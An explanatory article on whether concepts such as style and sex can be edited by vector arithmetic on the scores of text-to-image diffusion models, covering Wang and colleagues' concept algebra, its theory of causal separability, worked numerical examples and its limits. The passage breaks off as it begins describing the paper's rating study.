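# Linear concept subspaces in text-to-image diffusion models, and whether concepts can be edited by vector arithmetic

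## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction or a subspace?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, and the prompt influences every step. These models can combine things that rarely or never occurred together in their training images, such as a subject and a style of painting. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) take this ability as a hint that the model represents concepts in a way that lets one manipulate them separately. A concept here is a property of an image that a caption could mention, such as species or style, together with its possible values.

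In the linear version of the idea, each concept has its own direction or subspace in some space of vectors that the model computes. If so, linear algebra should be enough to change a picture's style without changing its subject. The strength of this claim depends on which vectors it refers to and on what "has its own direction" means.

### From noise to picture

The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and blends the image with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

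$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

As the level $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network predicts $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training lowers the squared error of that prediction. No network could recover the exact noise from one noisy image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the best prediction under squared error is the average of all the noise that could have produced that image.

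To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a fraction of the prediction and adds a little fresh noise. The original experiments used 1,000 steps.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) added text conditioning to diffusion models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller array (the latent) and expands it again, then ran the whole denoising process on latents to save computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, which is a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion, an open model that follows this design.

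The text embedding reaches the denoising network, a U-Net, through layers of cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi,\quad K = W_K\,\tau,\quad V = W_V\,\tau$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the activations, which are the previous layer's output vectors at each image position, and $\tau$ for the text embedding. The three $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. Each image position produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. For each position, the layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A patch that is turning into fur can therefore receive mostly the value of the token "dog".

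### The noise prediction as a score

The score is the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image given a prompt. It points in the direction that makes the image more probable under that prompt. A diffusion model never computes this probability, but its noise prediction equals the score up to a known factor.

Suppose the clean image $x_0$ is fixed. Its noisy versions then form a Gaussian cloud around $\alpha_t x_0$ with spread $\sigma_t$, and the gradient of the log density of that cloud is

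$$-\frac{x_t - \alpha_t x_0}{\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_t}$$

In reality many clean images could lie behind $x_t$. Averaging the left side over them gives the score of the noisy image, and averaging the right side gives the average noise, which is what the network learns to output. With a prompt $c$, therefore,

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c)$$

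*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes noise prediction as a reparameterized form of score regression. The factor $-\sigma_t$ relating the two depends only on the step, so an edit that adds, subtracts or projects noise predictions at one step is equivalent to the same edit on scores.

The equality holds for an ideally trained network. Ho and Salimans (2022) caution in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function.

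Their paper also introduced the piece of vector arithmetic from which it takes its name. During training they sometimes replace the condition with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise with and without it. The sampler then combines both predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Wang and colleagues use this form. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_c - w\,\epsilon_\varnothing$, so their $w$ is smaller by one. In Wang and colleagues' form, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger weight extrapolates beyond it. For example, if one coordinate of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a weight of 3 gives 1.1.

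By Bayes' rule, the difference in the bracket would equal $-\sigma_t$ times the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$ if the scores were exact, so guiding with it makes the image easier to recognise as an instance of the prompt. Classifier-free guidance already treats a difference of two vectors as a meaningful direction, but that direction represents the entire prompt, including its subject, style and anything else the words convey.

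### King, queen and the four places to look

The hope of finding one direction per concept comes from word vectors. Word2vec assigns each word a vector based on the words that occur around it. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that, with these vectors, king minus man plus woman lands near queen. This means that the step from queen to king roughly equals the step from woman to man, and we can call that step the direction of sex. Wang and colleagues start from this example and look for the same structure in image models.

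The example is weaker than its fame suggests. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, review known defects in the standard test, which checks whether queen is the nearest word to the computed point. The test excludes the three input words from the search. If they are included, the nearest word is usually the starting word, here king. Queen comes out nearest largely because it was already close to king.

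If countries sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, the steps from France to Paris and from China to Beijing will look parallel, but so will the steps from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones, using a benchmark of forty relations with fifty word pairs each. Several standard embeddings did encode the relations on this fairer test. The regularity is therefore real, but the queen example is not good evidence for it. A striking image edit on a few prompts may likewise be due more to how similar the two images already were than to the vector.

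Researchers have looked for concept vectors in four places in text-to-image models, since these models have no single table of word vectors to search. How widely an edit takes effect depends on which of the four it changes.

| Place | What the vector is | What an edit there affects |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The noise prediction, as large as the noisy latent and new at every step | The current step of one image, and through it the later steps |
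| Text embedding | One vector per token, fixed for a given prompt | The keys and values of every cross-attention layer |
| Activations | What one layer computes at one position and one step | Everything that the network computes from them |
| Weights | The learned numbers themselves, such as those in $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Every image that the altered model makes |

Wang and colleagues chose to edit the score. They point out that earlier work, on models without text control, had manipulated activations in the bottleneck of the U-Net, its narrowest layer, and that making their own edits there would save a lot of computation. A direction that works in one of these representations may not work in another. For example, the softmax and many other nonlinear operations lie between the text embedding and the score, so adding two text embeddings does not generally add the corresponding scores.

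### Directions, subspaces and projection

A concept direction is a single vector meant to change one concept when added to a representation. One direction can be enough for a concept with two values but may not be enough for three, since the step from cat to dog and the step from cat to horse can point in different directions. The concept subspace is the span of all the directions in which a representation moves when only that concept changes, meaning every vector that can be made by scaling those directions and adding them. In the simplest case, where each change of value always produces the same step, two values give a line and three give at most a plane.

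Projection splits a vector into the part inside such a subspace and the part outside it. For a line along $u$, the orthogonal projection of $x$ is

$$Px = \frac{x \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

and the remainder, $x - Px$, is perpendicular to $u$. For a larger subspace one collects perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix $B$ and uses $P = BB^{\top}$. An edit can then swap the part inside and keep the part outside:

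$$x_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,x_{\text{orig}} + P\,x_{\text{new}}$$

Wang and colleagues apply this rule to scores.

Suppose a prompt is represented by a vector with three coordinates, for style, subject and background. The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" gives (3, 1, 2), and "Fauvism style" gives (-1, 4, 0). The second prompt has a 4 for subject although it mentions no subject, because a picture in the Fauvist style still has to show something. Adding the two vectors gives (2, 5, 2), which matches neither prompt's style and changes the subject from 1 to 5. Replacing only the first vector's style coordinate with the second's gives (-1, 1, 2), which has the new style and keeps the original subject and background.

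The arithmetic is trivial once the right axis is known. In a real model, most of the difficulty is finding that axis.

### Four claims that share one name

Work on language models calls the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), it is "not one hypothesis but a family", and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the linear direction as a notion that can satisfy progressively stronger properties. For editing images, four claims need keeping apart:

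1. A linear probe can read the concept off the vectors. (A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold.)
2. Adding a vector changes the concept in the image.
3. The addition changes that concept and nothing else. This is isolation.
4. As one adds a growing multiple of the vector, the image passes through sensible intermediate states.

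Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports a formal framework that connects subspaces, probing and intervention, but such a framework relies on assumptions, and experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained model satisfies them.

The direction that reads a concept from an activation can differ from the direction that changes only that concept, even in two dimensions. Let an activation be $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is the concept, +1 or -1, and $n$ is something unrelated that varies a lot, such as brightness. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $c$, so the perfect probe has weights (1, -1). Adding that vector to an activation with $c = -1$ raises the probe's output to +1, but it also lowers $n$ by 1, which makes the picture darker. The vector that changes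 the concept alone is (2, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form. The standard linear probe multiplies the difference between the two class averages by the inverse of the scatter within the classes, which usually turns the probe away from the direction of that difference.

Steering, which adds a vector to the activations during generation, can also have no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a language model's activations but not aligned with its output, and steering has no effect on these. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared the probe's confidence with the effect of steering, case by case, in a medical language model and found no correlation (r = -0.002).

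In at least one case, a direction that probes can read from a diffusion model's activations also affects its output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained probes to read the direction of motion in videos of a rolling ball, then pushed the activations towards the probe's "rightward" vector. The experiment used only random seeds for which the ball rolled left without the push, so any ball that rolled right had reversed because of it. In every model tested, the push reversed far more balls than a leftward control did, and more than asking for rightward motion in the prompt did. However, this was a favourable test, because the experimenters chose the simplest target for which they could get a usable steering direction. Their measure also counts only reversals, so a video in which the ball reversed and changed colour would count as a success.

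Isolation also concerns the colour. It most often fails because the estimated direction is slightly off. Suppose that in the three-number example the estimated style direction is (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), because the pictures used to estimate it differed in subject as well as style. The swap then gives (2.5, 0.5, 2), which barely changes the style and changes the subject by the same amount. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept is linearly present, the direction recovered from a finite set of examples can pick up other factors that occur alongside it. In the medical model, 88 percent of the signal in the contrast between the two sets of cases was shared with computation that the task needed, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

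A probe can read a concept accurately even when an orthogonal projection would not isolate it. If an invertible linear map changes the coordinates of the space, a probe with adjusted weights can read the concept as well as before. But such maps generally don't preserve right angles, so an orthogonal projection that isolated the concept in the old coordinates may also change other concepts in the new ones. Some pairs of concepts can't be isolated in any coordinates, because the image has no separate part for each. Wang and colleagues call the condition that excludes such pairs causal separability.

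Wang and colleagues report a result that suggests the midpoint between two values of a concept can be meaningful. When they replaced the sex part of a prompt's score with the average of the parts for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", the samples showed androgynous figures. This is only one point, for a concept that has a recognisable middle. It does not show whether the images a quarter and three quarters of the way along are also sensible, or whether the natural route between the two values is a curve rather than a straight line. Moving further along a direction also does not reliably produce more of the same change. In a toy example with three classes of points, Ho and Salimans show that as the guidance weight grows, each class moves away from the others and contracts into a smaller region, so the samples become more typical of their class and less varied.

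## Why would a prompt's score split into separate parts for separate concepts?

We can swap the style part of a prompt's score only if the score contains a term that depends on the style and on nothing else in the prompt. The training objective does not require such a term, but Wang and colleagues prove that the score has one if style and subject affect separate parts of the image. Their proof uses only probability theory, so it applies to any architecture. However, it is about the exact score, which a trained network only approximates.

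### A prompt as a distribution over concept values

The theory begins with how captioned images arise. A physical process produces an image, then a person looks at it, sums up what matters in it and writes a caption from that summary. Formally, a concept is any variable that can be computed from the summary. For example, whether the picture contains a mathematician is a concept, but whether pixel 14 is red is not, because caption writers ignore such details.

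Someone who sees only the caption has to work backwards and can do so only with probabilities. The prompt "a mathematician" might give 99 percent to pictures that contain a mathematician, while "a person" leaves the sex open. Wang and colleagues call these probabilities the prompt's concept distribution. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for the image, $z$ and $w$ for the values of two concepts such as style and subject, and $Q_c(z,w)$ for the concept distribution. Then

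$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{z,w} p(x \mid z,w)\, Q_c(z,w)$$

The formula holds if the two concepts are sufficient for the prompt, meaning that the wording carries no information about the image beyond the concepts' values. For example, profession alone is sufficient for the prompt "a nurse", even though the prompt often produces a hospital in the background. The hospital appears because nurses work in hospitals, and the wording adds nothing else about the background.

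There are far more concept distributions than prompts. This is useful for editing because an edited vector that no English phrase would produce can still correspond to a mix of concept values.

### Arithmetic composability

A representation, in this theory, is a function of the concept distribution that determines which images the model makes and how often. It is arithmetically composable with respect to two concepts if independent concepts contribute separate summands. That is, whenever $Q(z,w) = Q_Z(z)\,Q_W(w)$,

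$$\mathrm{Rep}(Q_Z Q_W) = \mathrm{Rep}_Z(Q_Z) + \mathrm{Rep}_W(Q_W)$$

The first term lies in a fixed vector space, $\mathcal{R}_Z$, and the second in another, $\mathcal{R}_W$. Changing the style then changes only the first term, and by the same vector whether the subject is a mathematician or a power plant.

The definition excludes distributions in which the concepts depend on each other. For example, if a distribution gives half its probability to men in oil paint and half to women in watercolour, stating the probabilities for sex and medium separately would lose the link between them. But a prompt that fixes the value of one concept always meets the definition, whatever distribution it gives the other. The definition therefore covers "a nurse" for profession and background, even though nurses and hospitals appear together in the data.

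The representation that the theory uses is the score:

$$s[Q](x) = \nabla_x \log \sum_{z,w} p(x \mid z,w)\, Q(z,w)$$

For a prompt's own concept distribution, this is the ordinary prompted score, which a trained model already provides. The score assigns a vector to every possible image, so $\mathcal{R}_Z$ is a space of functions. The sampler evaluates the score only at the current noisy image, where its value is an ordinary vector. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline distribution gives the centred score.

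### Causal separability and the proof

Causal separability is the condition under which the centred score is composable. An image satisfies it for two concepts if one can write

$$x = g(x_Z, x_W, \xi)$$

with $g$ invertible and differentiable, and

$$p(x_Z, x_W, \xi \mid z, w) = p(x_Z \mid z)\, p(x_W \mid w)\, p(\xi)$$

A painter following this recipe would make the style part knowing only the style, the subject part knowing only the subject, and the remainder $\xi$ knowing neither, then combine the three using the function $g$. Style can affect every pixel, so the parts need not be regions of the canvas, but it must be possible to recover all three from the finished image.

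Wang and colleagues also require the parts to be unique, though their proof works without this. The parts can't strictly be unique, because doubling every number in $x_Z$ and halving them again inside $g$ gives another valid choice.

Start with the density of the image when both concepts have fixed values. Changing variables from the image to its parts gives

$$p(x \mid z,w) = p(x_Z \mid z)\, p(x_W \mid w)\, p(\xi)\, J(x)$$

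where $J(x)$ is the factor by which volumes change between the image and its parts. It depends on the image but not on $z$ or $w$.

Now average over a distribution in which the two concepts are independent. The sum over all pairs of values becomes a product of two separate sums:

$$p[Q](x) = p_Z(x)\, p_W(x)\, p(\xi)\, J(x), \qquad p_Z(x) = \sum_z p(x_Z \mid z)\, Q_Z(z)$$

with $p_W$ defined in the same way. The distribution over men in oil and women in watercolour fails at this point, because it gives a sum of two products, which generally does not factorise.

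The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$s[Q](x) = \nabla_x \log p_Z(x) + \nabla_x \log p_W(x) + \nabla_x \log\big(p(\xi)J(x)\big)$$

The first term depends only on the distribution over $z$, the second only on the distribution over $w$, and the third on neither. Subtracting the score of a baseline whose concepts are also independent cancels the third term and leaves one difference per concept, as the definition requires.

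The same cancellation gives a way to find a concept subspace. If two prompts have the same distribution over $w$ and differ only in their distribution over $z$, the difference between their scores contains only the $z$ part. Any shared distribution over $w$ yields the same subspace, so the prompts "a man" and "a woman" should work as well as a longer pair. The editing algorithm estimates its subspaces from such differences.

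The theorem gives a way to compute the score for a prompt that the network has learned badly, such as one for a power plant in a Baroque painting. If the network's scores are accurate for a power plant and for Baroque paintings of other things, then the right parts of those scores add up to what an ideal model would compute for the combination. The theorem does not explain how a network combines concepts it has rarely seen together, because it assumes that the model has learned the true distribution for every prompt, including the combined one.

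### Deer and humans

Wang and colleagues illustrate a violation of the condition with sex and species, where the species is deer or human. Species plausibly determines some features of the image by itself, such as fur or skin and a snout or a nose. But the features that show sex depend on the species, because male deer have antlers and men do not.

Additive scores would require the following two differences to agree at every image:

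$$s[\text{male deer}] - s[\text{female deer}] = s[\text{man}] - s[\text{woman}]$$

In a half-finished picture, the difference on the left would mostly concern the space above the animal's head, while the one on the right might concern the jaw and hair. The two need not match, and an attempt to change a nurse's sex with the deer direction failed.

Two concepts can be correlated without interacting in this way. Most training pictures of mathematicians may show men, but female mathematicians' faces vary in the same way as other women's faces. Separability is about how the image depends on the two values, $p(x \mid z,w)$, not how often the values occur together.

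For many pairs of concepts, it is less clear whether they are separable. A Cubist portrait may misplace an eye or a nose, but a Cubist house has neither to misplace. One could argue that style and subject therefore interact, or one could describe Cubism abstractly enough ("break the object into planes") to give it its own part of the score. The theory gives no way to measure how far a pair is from being separable, or how large an error a small departure causes.

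### How many dimensions a concept needs

Wang and colleagues show that the subspace for a concept with $L$ values has at most $L-1$ dimensions at a given image. This limit matters because the subspace would be of little use if finding it took thousands of prompts.

To see why, write $v_l(x)$ for the $z$ term of the score when the concept has the pure value $l$. For a mixture of values, differentiating the logarithm gives a weighted average:

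$$\nabla_x \log p_Z(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \pi_l(x)\, v_l(x), \qquad \pi_l(x) = \frac{Q_Z(l)\,p(x_Z \mid l)}{\sum_k Q_Z(k)\,p(x_Z \mid k)}$$

By Bayes' rule, $\pi_l(x)$ is the probability of value $l$ given what the image already shows. The weights sum to one, so subtracting $v_1$ leaves a combination of the $L-1$ steps from value 1 to each of the others:

$$\nabla_x \log p_Z(x) - v_1(x) = \sum_{l=2}^{L} \pi_l(x)\,\big(v_l(x) - v_1(x)\big)$$

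Two prompts are therefore enough for sex.

These weights probably also explain why averaging the scores for a male and a female nurse gave androgynous figures, while "a person" gives men and women. With "a person", the weights change as the picture takes shape. Once a face begins to look female, the weight on "female" rises, and the remaining steps make the face look more female. The average keeps both weights at one half throughout, so the later steps don't favor either sex.

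For a concept like style, which has dozens of values, the bound of $L-1$ is not much help. But a style may be made up of smaller attributes such as colour, brush stroke and texture. If each attribute controls its own share of the style part, the argument that separated style from subject also separates the attributes, and the dimension is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - 1)$$

where attribute $k$ has $L_k$ values. Three attributes with five values each make 125 styles, but they need at most 12 dimensions instead of 124. The catch is that the attributes have to be separable from one another. That is doubtful for brush stroke and texture, since thick strokes change the texture of the paint.

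These bounds apply at a single image. The image changes at each denoising step, and the subspace may rotate as it does. A concept with two values has a line at every step, but the line's direction may differ between steps. In the king and queen example, by contrast, one direction was supposed to work everywhere for words. Over all images together, $\mathcal{R}_Z$ usually has infinitely many dimensions, because each distribution over the values gives weights that vary across images in a different way.

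### When the subspaces are not perpendicular

Because $g$ is invertible, the subspaces of two separable concepts share only the zero vector at any given image, but the proof does not show that they are perpendicular. Concept algebra still uses orthogonal projection. A small calculation, which is not in Wang and colleagues' paper, shows the consequence.

Let an image consist of two numbers. Draw $u$ from a Gaussian with mean $z$ and $v$ from a Gaussian with mean $w$, independently and both with variance 1, and let the image be

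$$x = (x_1, x_2) = (u+v,\ v)$$

This image is causally separable. The $w$ part is $x_2$ and the $z$ part is $x_1 - x_2$, even though the first coordinate mixes the two. The log density is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2 - z)^2 - \tfrac12 (x_2 - w)^2$$

and its gradient is

$$s(x) = z\,(1,-1) + w\,(0,1) + (\text{a vector that depends only on } x)$$

So $(1,-1)$ spans the $z$ subspace and $(0,1)$ spans the $w$ subspace. The angle between them is 135 degrees.

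Suppose we want to change $z$ alone, and the new prompt raises $z$ by 2 but also raises $w$ by 1. The score changes by

$$2\,(1,-1) + 1\,(0,1) = (2,-1)$$

Projecting this change orthogonally onto $(1,-1)$ gives

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1)}{2}\,(1,-1) = (1.5,\,-1.5)$$

which is exactly the change that a prompt raising $z$ by 1.5, and leaving $w$ alone, would have produced. The edit succeeds at isolation, since $w$ stays fixed, but $z$ rises by 1.5 instead of 2.

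The shortfall grows with the unwanted difference between the prompts. If the new prompt raised $w$ by 4, the projected change would be zero, so the edit would do nothing. If it raised $w$ by 6, the edit would lower $z$ by 1. If the two prompts have the same $w$, the projection is exact, whatever the angle.

Projecting parallel to $(0,1)$ instead of at right angles to $(1,-1)$ would recover the full 2, but that requires knowing the $w$ subspace. In a real image, $w$ stands for everything except the target concept, and it would be hard to write prompts that cover all of that.

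### Separability at every noise level

The argument so far has assumed a clean image, but the sampler uses the scores of noisy images. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues state that their results therefore require causal separability at all noise levels. This is a much stronger condition, because noise is added to the image's coordinates regardless of how the concepts divide the image.

If we add independent noise $n_1$ and $n_2$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, to the two numbers in the example, the earlier formulas for the parts give $u + n_1 - n_2$ and $v + n_2$. Both contain $n_2$, so they have covariance $-\sigma^2$ and are no longer independent.

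Some of the additivity survives. For prompts that fix both $z$ and $w$, the noisy image is still Gaussian and the score is still a sum of a $z$ term and a $w$ term. But the directions of the two terms turn as the noise grows, and the result of the same edit changes with them:

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | $z$ direction | $w$ direction | Angle | Rise in $z$ when the prompt asks for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
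| 0 | (1, -1) | (0, 1) | 135° | 1.5 |
| 1 | (2, -1) | (1, 2) | 90° | 2 |
| 9 | (10, -1) | (9, 10) | 54° | 2.79 |
| Very large | close to (1, 0) | close to (1, 1) | close to 45° | close to 3 |

A sampler moves up this table, from heavy noise to none. It would push $z$ too far in the early steps and not far enough in the last ones.

The score may not split when a prompt leaves the value of $z$ open. It is then a weighted average over the values of $z$, with weights that depend on how well the image fits each value. Without noise, that fit depends only on $x_1 - x_2$. With noise, it also depends on $w$, the other concept's value, so the $z$ term changes with $w$ and the score is no longer a sum of separate terms.

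Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, study a related condition, factorized conditionals, in which each concept controls its own group of coordinates. These groups stay independent when independent noise is added to every coordinate. They also stay independent if the coordinates are rotated, because rotation does not change Gaussian noise that has equal variance in all directions. This argument does not hold for other invertible maps.

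They also tested this on synthetic data with four numbers per sample, combining two concepts by adding their exact scores to rule out learning error. An ordinary diffusion sampler produced the right combination when the concepts had separate coordinates and when those coordinates were rotated, but failed when they were transformed by a non-orthogonal map. Langevin dynamics, a sampler that can run on the noise-free distribution, still succeeded on the same data, so the combination was sound and the failure came from the noisy steps.

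Style and subject are unlikely to occupy perpendicular sets of coordinates in a real model's latent. Most pairs of concepts that people want to edit are therefore unlikely to be exactly separable at every noise level. The theorem is better evidence that an approximate split is possible than that any given model has one.

### The counterpart in language models

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this definition of concepts to make the linear representation hypothesis precise for text. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $\lambda$, has a vector $\gamma$ for each word, and makes the next word's probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma)$. If the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel, their shared direction works as a probe on $\lambda$, and a suitable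 linear map turns it into a steering vector that leaves separable concepts unchanged. Their version of causal separability requires only that every combination of values exist, as with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". "Buck", "doe", "man" and "woman" pass that test, although the corresponding images fail the stricter one. Training fixes the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, so ordinary right angles between them have no special meaning. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and estimate it from the inverse covariance of the word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they found a consistent direction for 26 of 27 concepts (the exception was the step from a thing to its part), and most pairs were nearly perpendicular. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large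 Language Models*, extend the account to concepts with several values, which form polytopes such as triangles. The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, even random concepts are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. They also note that the theory covers only the model's last layer.

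The same choice of inner product would repair the two-number edit, at least without noise. For a fixed prompt, the inverse covariance of the scores is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under the inner product $a^{\top} M b$, the vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular. Projecting the change $(2,-1)$ onto the $z$ subspace then gives $(2,-2)$, which recovers the full rise of 2. Once the image is noisy, the two directions are no longer perpendicular under the inverse covariance of its scores.

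## How does concept algebra edit one concept, and how well did it work?

Wang and colleagues built an editing method called concept algebra on this theory. The user writes an original prompt, such as "a portrait of a mathematician", and a new prompt that gives one concept the desired value. The user also writes a few spanning prompts, which differ in that concept and ideally nothing else. The method edits the noise prediction at every denoising step without changing the network's weights.

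Wang and colleagues tested concept algebra on Stable Diffusion in 2023, mostly on single examples. Their best evidence is a study in which ten people compared images. Two other groups have since measured how well the method balances the sexes in pictures of people at work, and their results are much less favorable.

### One denoising step

Suppose the concept is sex and the spanning prompts are "a man" and "a woman". At the current noisy image $x_t$, the network predicts the noise five times: for the empty prompt, the original prompt, the new prompt and each of the spanning prompts. In general there are $K+1$ spanning prompts, $c_0$ to $c_K$, and the method subtracts the first one's prediction from all the others:

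$$\Delta = \big[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_1)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_0),\ \dots,\ \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_K)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_0)\,\big]$$

Whatever the spanning prompts have in common should cancel, so the columns of $\Delta$ should span the concept subspace. Each column has as many entries as the latent, which is 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion.

A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular unit vectors for this span and orders them by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for. The method keeps the fewest vectors whose combined share passes a chosen variance threshold. For example, the columns (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a total squared length of 202. The vector (1, 0) accounts for 200 of that and (0, 1) for the other 2, so a threshold of 95 percent keeps only the first. Dropping the small remainder helps if it is error in the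 network's predictions, but if it is a real, faint difference between two styles, the edit can no longer express that difference. With only two spanning prompts, there is just one column, so nothing is dropped.

The kept vectors become the columns of $B$ in the projection $P = BB^\top$. Swapping the projected part then amounts to

$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}} = \epsilon_{\text{orig}} + P\,(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{orig}})$$

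The method takes the difference between the new and the original prediction, keeps the part that lies in the concept subspace, and adds that part to the original prediction. When the concept is sex, the added part is a multiple of the difference between the predictions for "a woman" and "a man".

The method applies classifier-free guidance last, using $\epsilon_{\text{edit}}$ in place of the prompted prediction. The sampler then takes its usual step to a slightly less noisy image. The subspace is only valid for one noisy image, so the method repeats the whole calculation at each step.

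Editing style requires more spanning prompts. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a list of styles and put each of the 28 it gave, from Art Deco to Dutch Golden Age, into the phrase "a portrait of a mathematician in ... style". The new prompt was "a portrait of a mathematician, in Fauvism style". They used the original prompt alone for the first 20 percent of the steps to preserve the content.

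That new prompt is what anyone would type to get a Fauvist mathematician. If the network's prediction for it differed from the original prediction only in style, $P$ would keep the entire difference and the edit would give the same result as typing the prompt. For style, concept algebra can do better than direct prompting only when the new prompt also changes the content and that change lies outside the style subspace, so that $P$ filters it out.

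### The cost

Ordinary guidance needs two network evaluations per step, one with the prompt and one without. Concept algebra needs five when the concept has two spanning prompts. The style edit needs 31 evaluations, 28 for the list and three for the empty, original and new prompts.

In a run of 50 steps, ordinary guidance takes 100 evaluations and a sex edit takes 250. A style edit takes 1,260, including two for each of the first ten steps, which use only the original prompt. A graphics card can process many prompts in parallel, which shortens the run time but doesn't reduce the total computation. The linear algebra takes little computation by comparison, since one can multiply by $B^\top$ and then by $B$ without forming the 16,384 by 16,384 matrix.

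Wang and colleagues concede that the procedure is burdensome and present the mathematical framework, rather than the procedure, as their contribution.

### Using a region of the picture as the subspace

A variant replaces the singular value decomposition with a mask that marks every entry of the latent where the noise predictions for two prompts differ. $P$ is then a diagonal matrix with ones at the marked entries and zeros elsewhere, which is also an orthogonal projection. In practice, the difference has to exceed a threshold, because a real network's predictions are hardly ever exactly equal. Blurring can smooth the resulting mask.

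Wang and colleagues used the mask to fix a model they had deliberately overfitted to a toy with DreamBooth. DreamBooth trains an image model further on a few photographs of an object, so that a made-up word ("sks") comes to stand for that object. After 800 training steps, when prompted for the toy in front of the Eiffel Tower, the model tended to show carpet, because the toy had been photographed on carpet.

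They made the mask by comparing the original model's predictions for "a toy" and "a soccer ball", with a threshold of 0.1. They used the fine-tuned model's prediction for "a sks toy" inside the mask and the original model's prediction for "a toy in front of the Eiffel Tower" outside it. For the last 6 percent of the steps, they used the fine-tuned model everywhere to keep the toy faithful. The resulting image showed the toy in front of the tower.

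This masking trick is useful, but it is weak evidence for linear concepts. The mask records only where the subject is. The experiment uses one prediction inside the mask and another outside it, so it would work just as well if the toy's identity had no direction of its own.

### A mathematician, a nurse and a king

The other examples do test directions. In the simplest ones, Wang and colleagues changed a black dog on a beach into a cat and a smiling expression into a gloomy one. They present these edits as evidence that many two-valued concepts have subspaces, but they show only pictures and report no success rate.

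The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced images of men. Replacing the sex part of its score with the sex part of the score for "a person" produced images of both men and women. The edit therefore transferred a distribution over the concept's values, as the theory predicts. But the images were not counted, so it is unclear how close the mixture came to that of "a person".

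The edit that averaged nurse scores to produce androgynous figures was a variation on this. The original prompt was "a portrait of a nurse", and the pair "a man" and "a woman" supplied the direction. This edit had an advantage over the mathematician edit because both prompts in the average describe nurses, so they differ from the original in little besides sex. "A person" and "a portrait of a mathematician" also differ in profession, and the projection can include some of that difference.

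Wang and colleagues used the prompt "a portrait of a king" to compare concept algebra with negative prompting, which subtracts the score of an unwanted prompt. With "male" as the unwanted prompt, negative prompting still produced men, and they report that it changed other things that go with being male. Concept algebra with the new prompt "female" did change the sex. However, the negative prompt specified only what to avoid, while concept algebra had a target. A fairer test would have compared concept algebra with adding the score for "female", or with typing "a portrait of a female king".

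### The rating study

The paper's only quantitative experiment paired each of seven styles with each of seven subjects. The styles included Baroque painting, Gothic stained glass and Victorian botanical illustration. The subjects included a nuclear power plant, a jazz concert and a contemporary office. Wang and colleagues chose them so that the 49 pairs would be rare in the training data, but they relied on judgement rather than counting captions.

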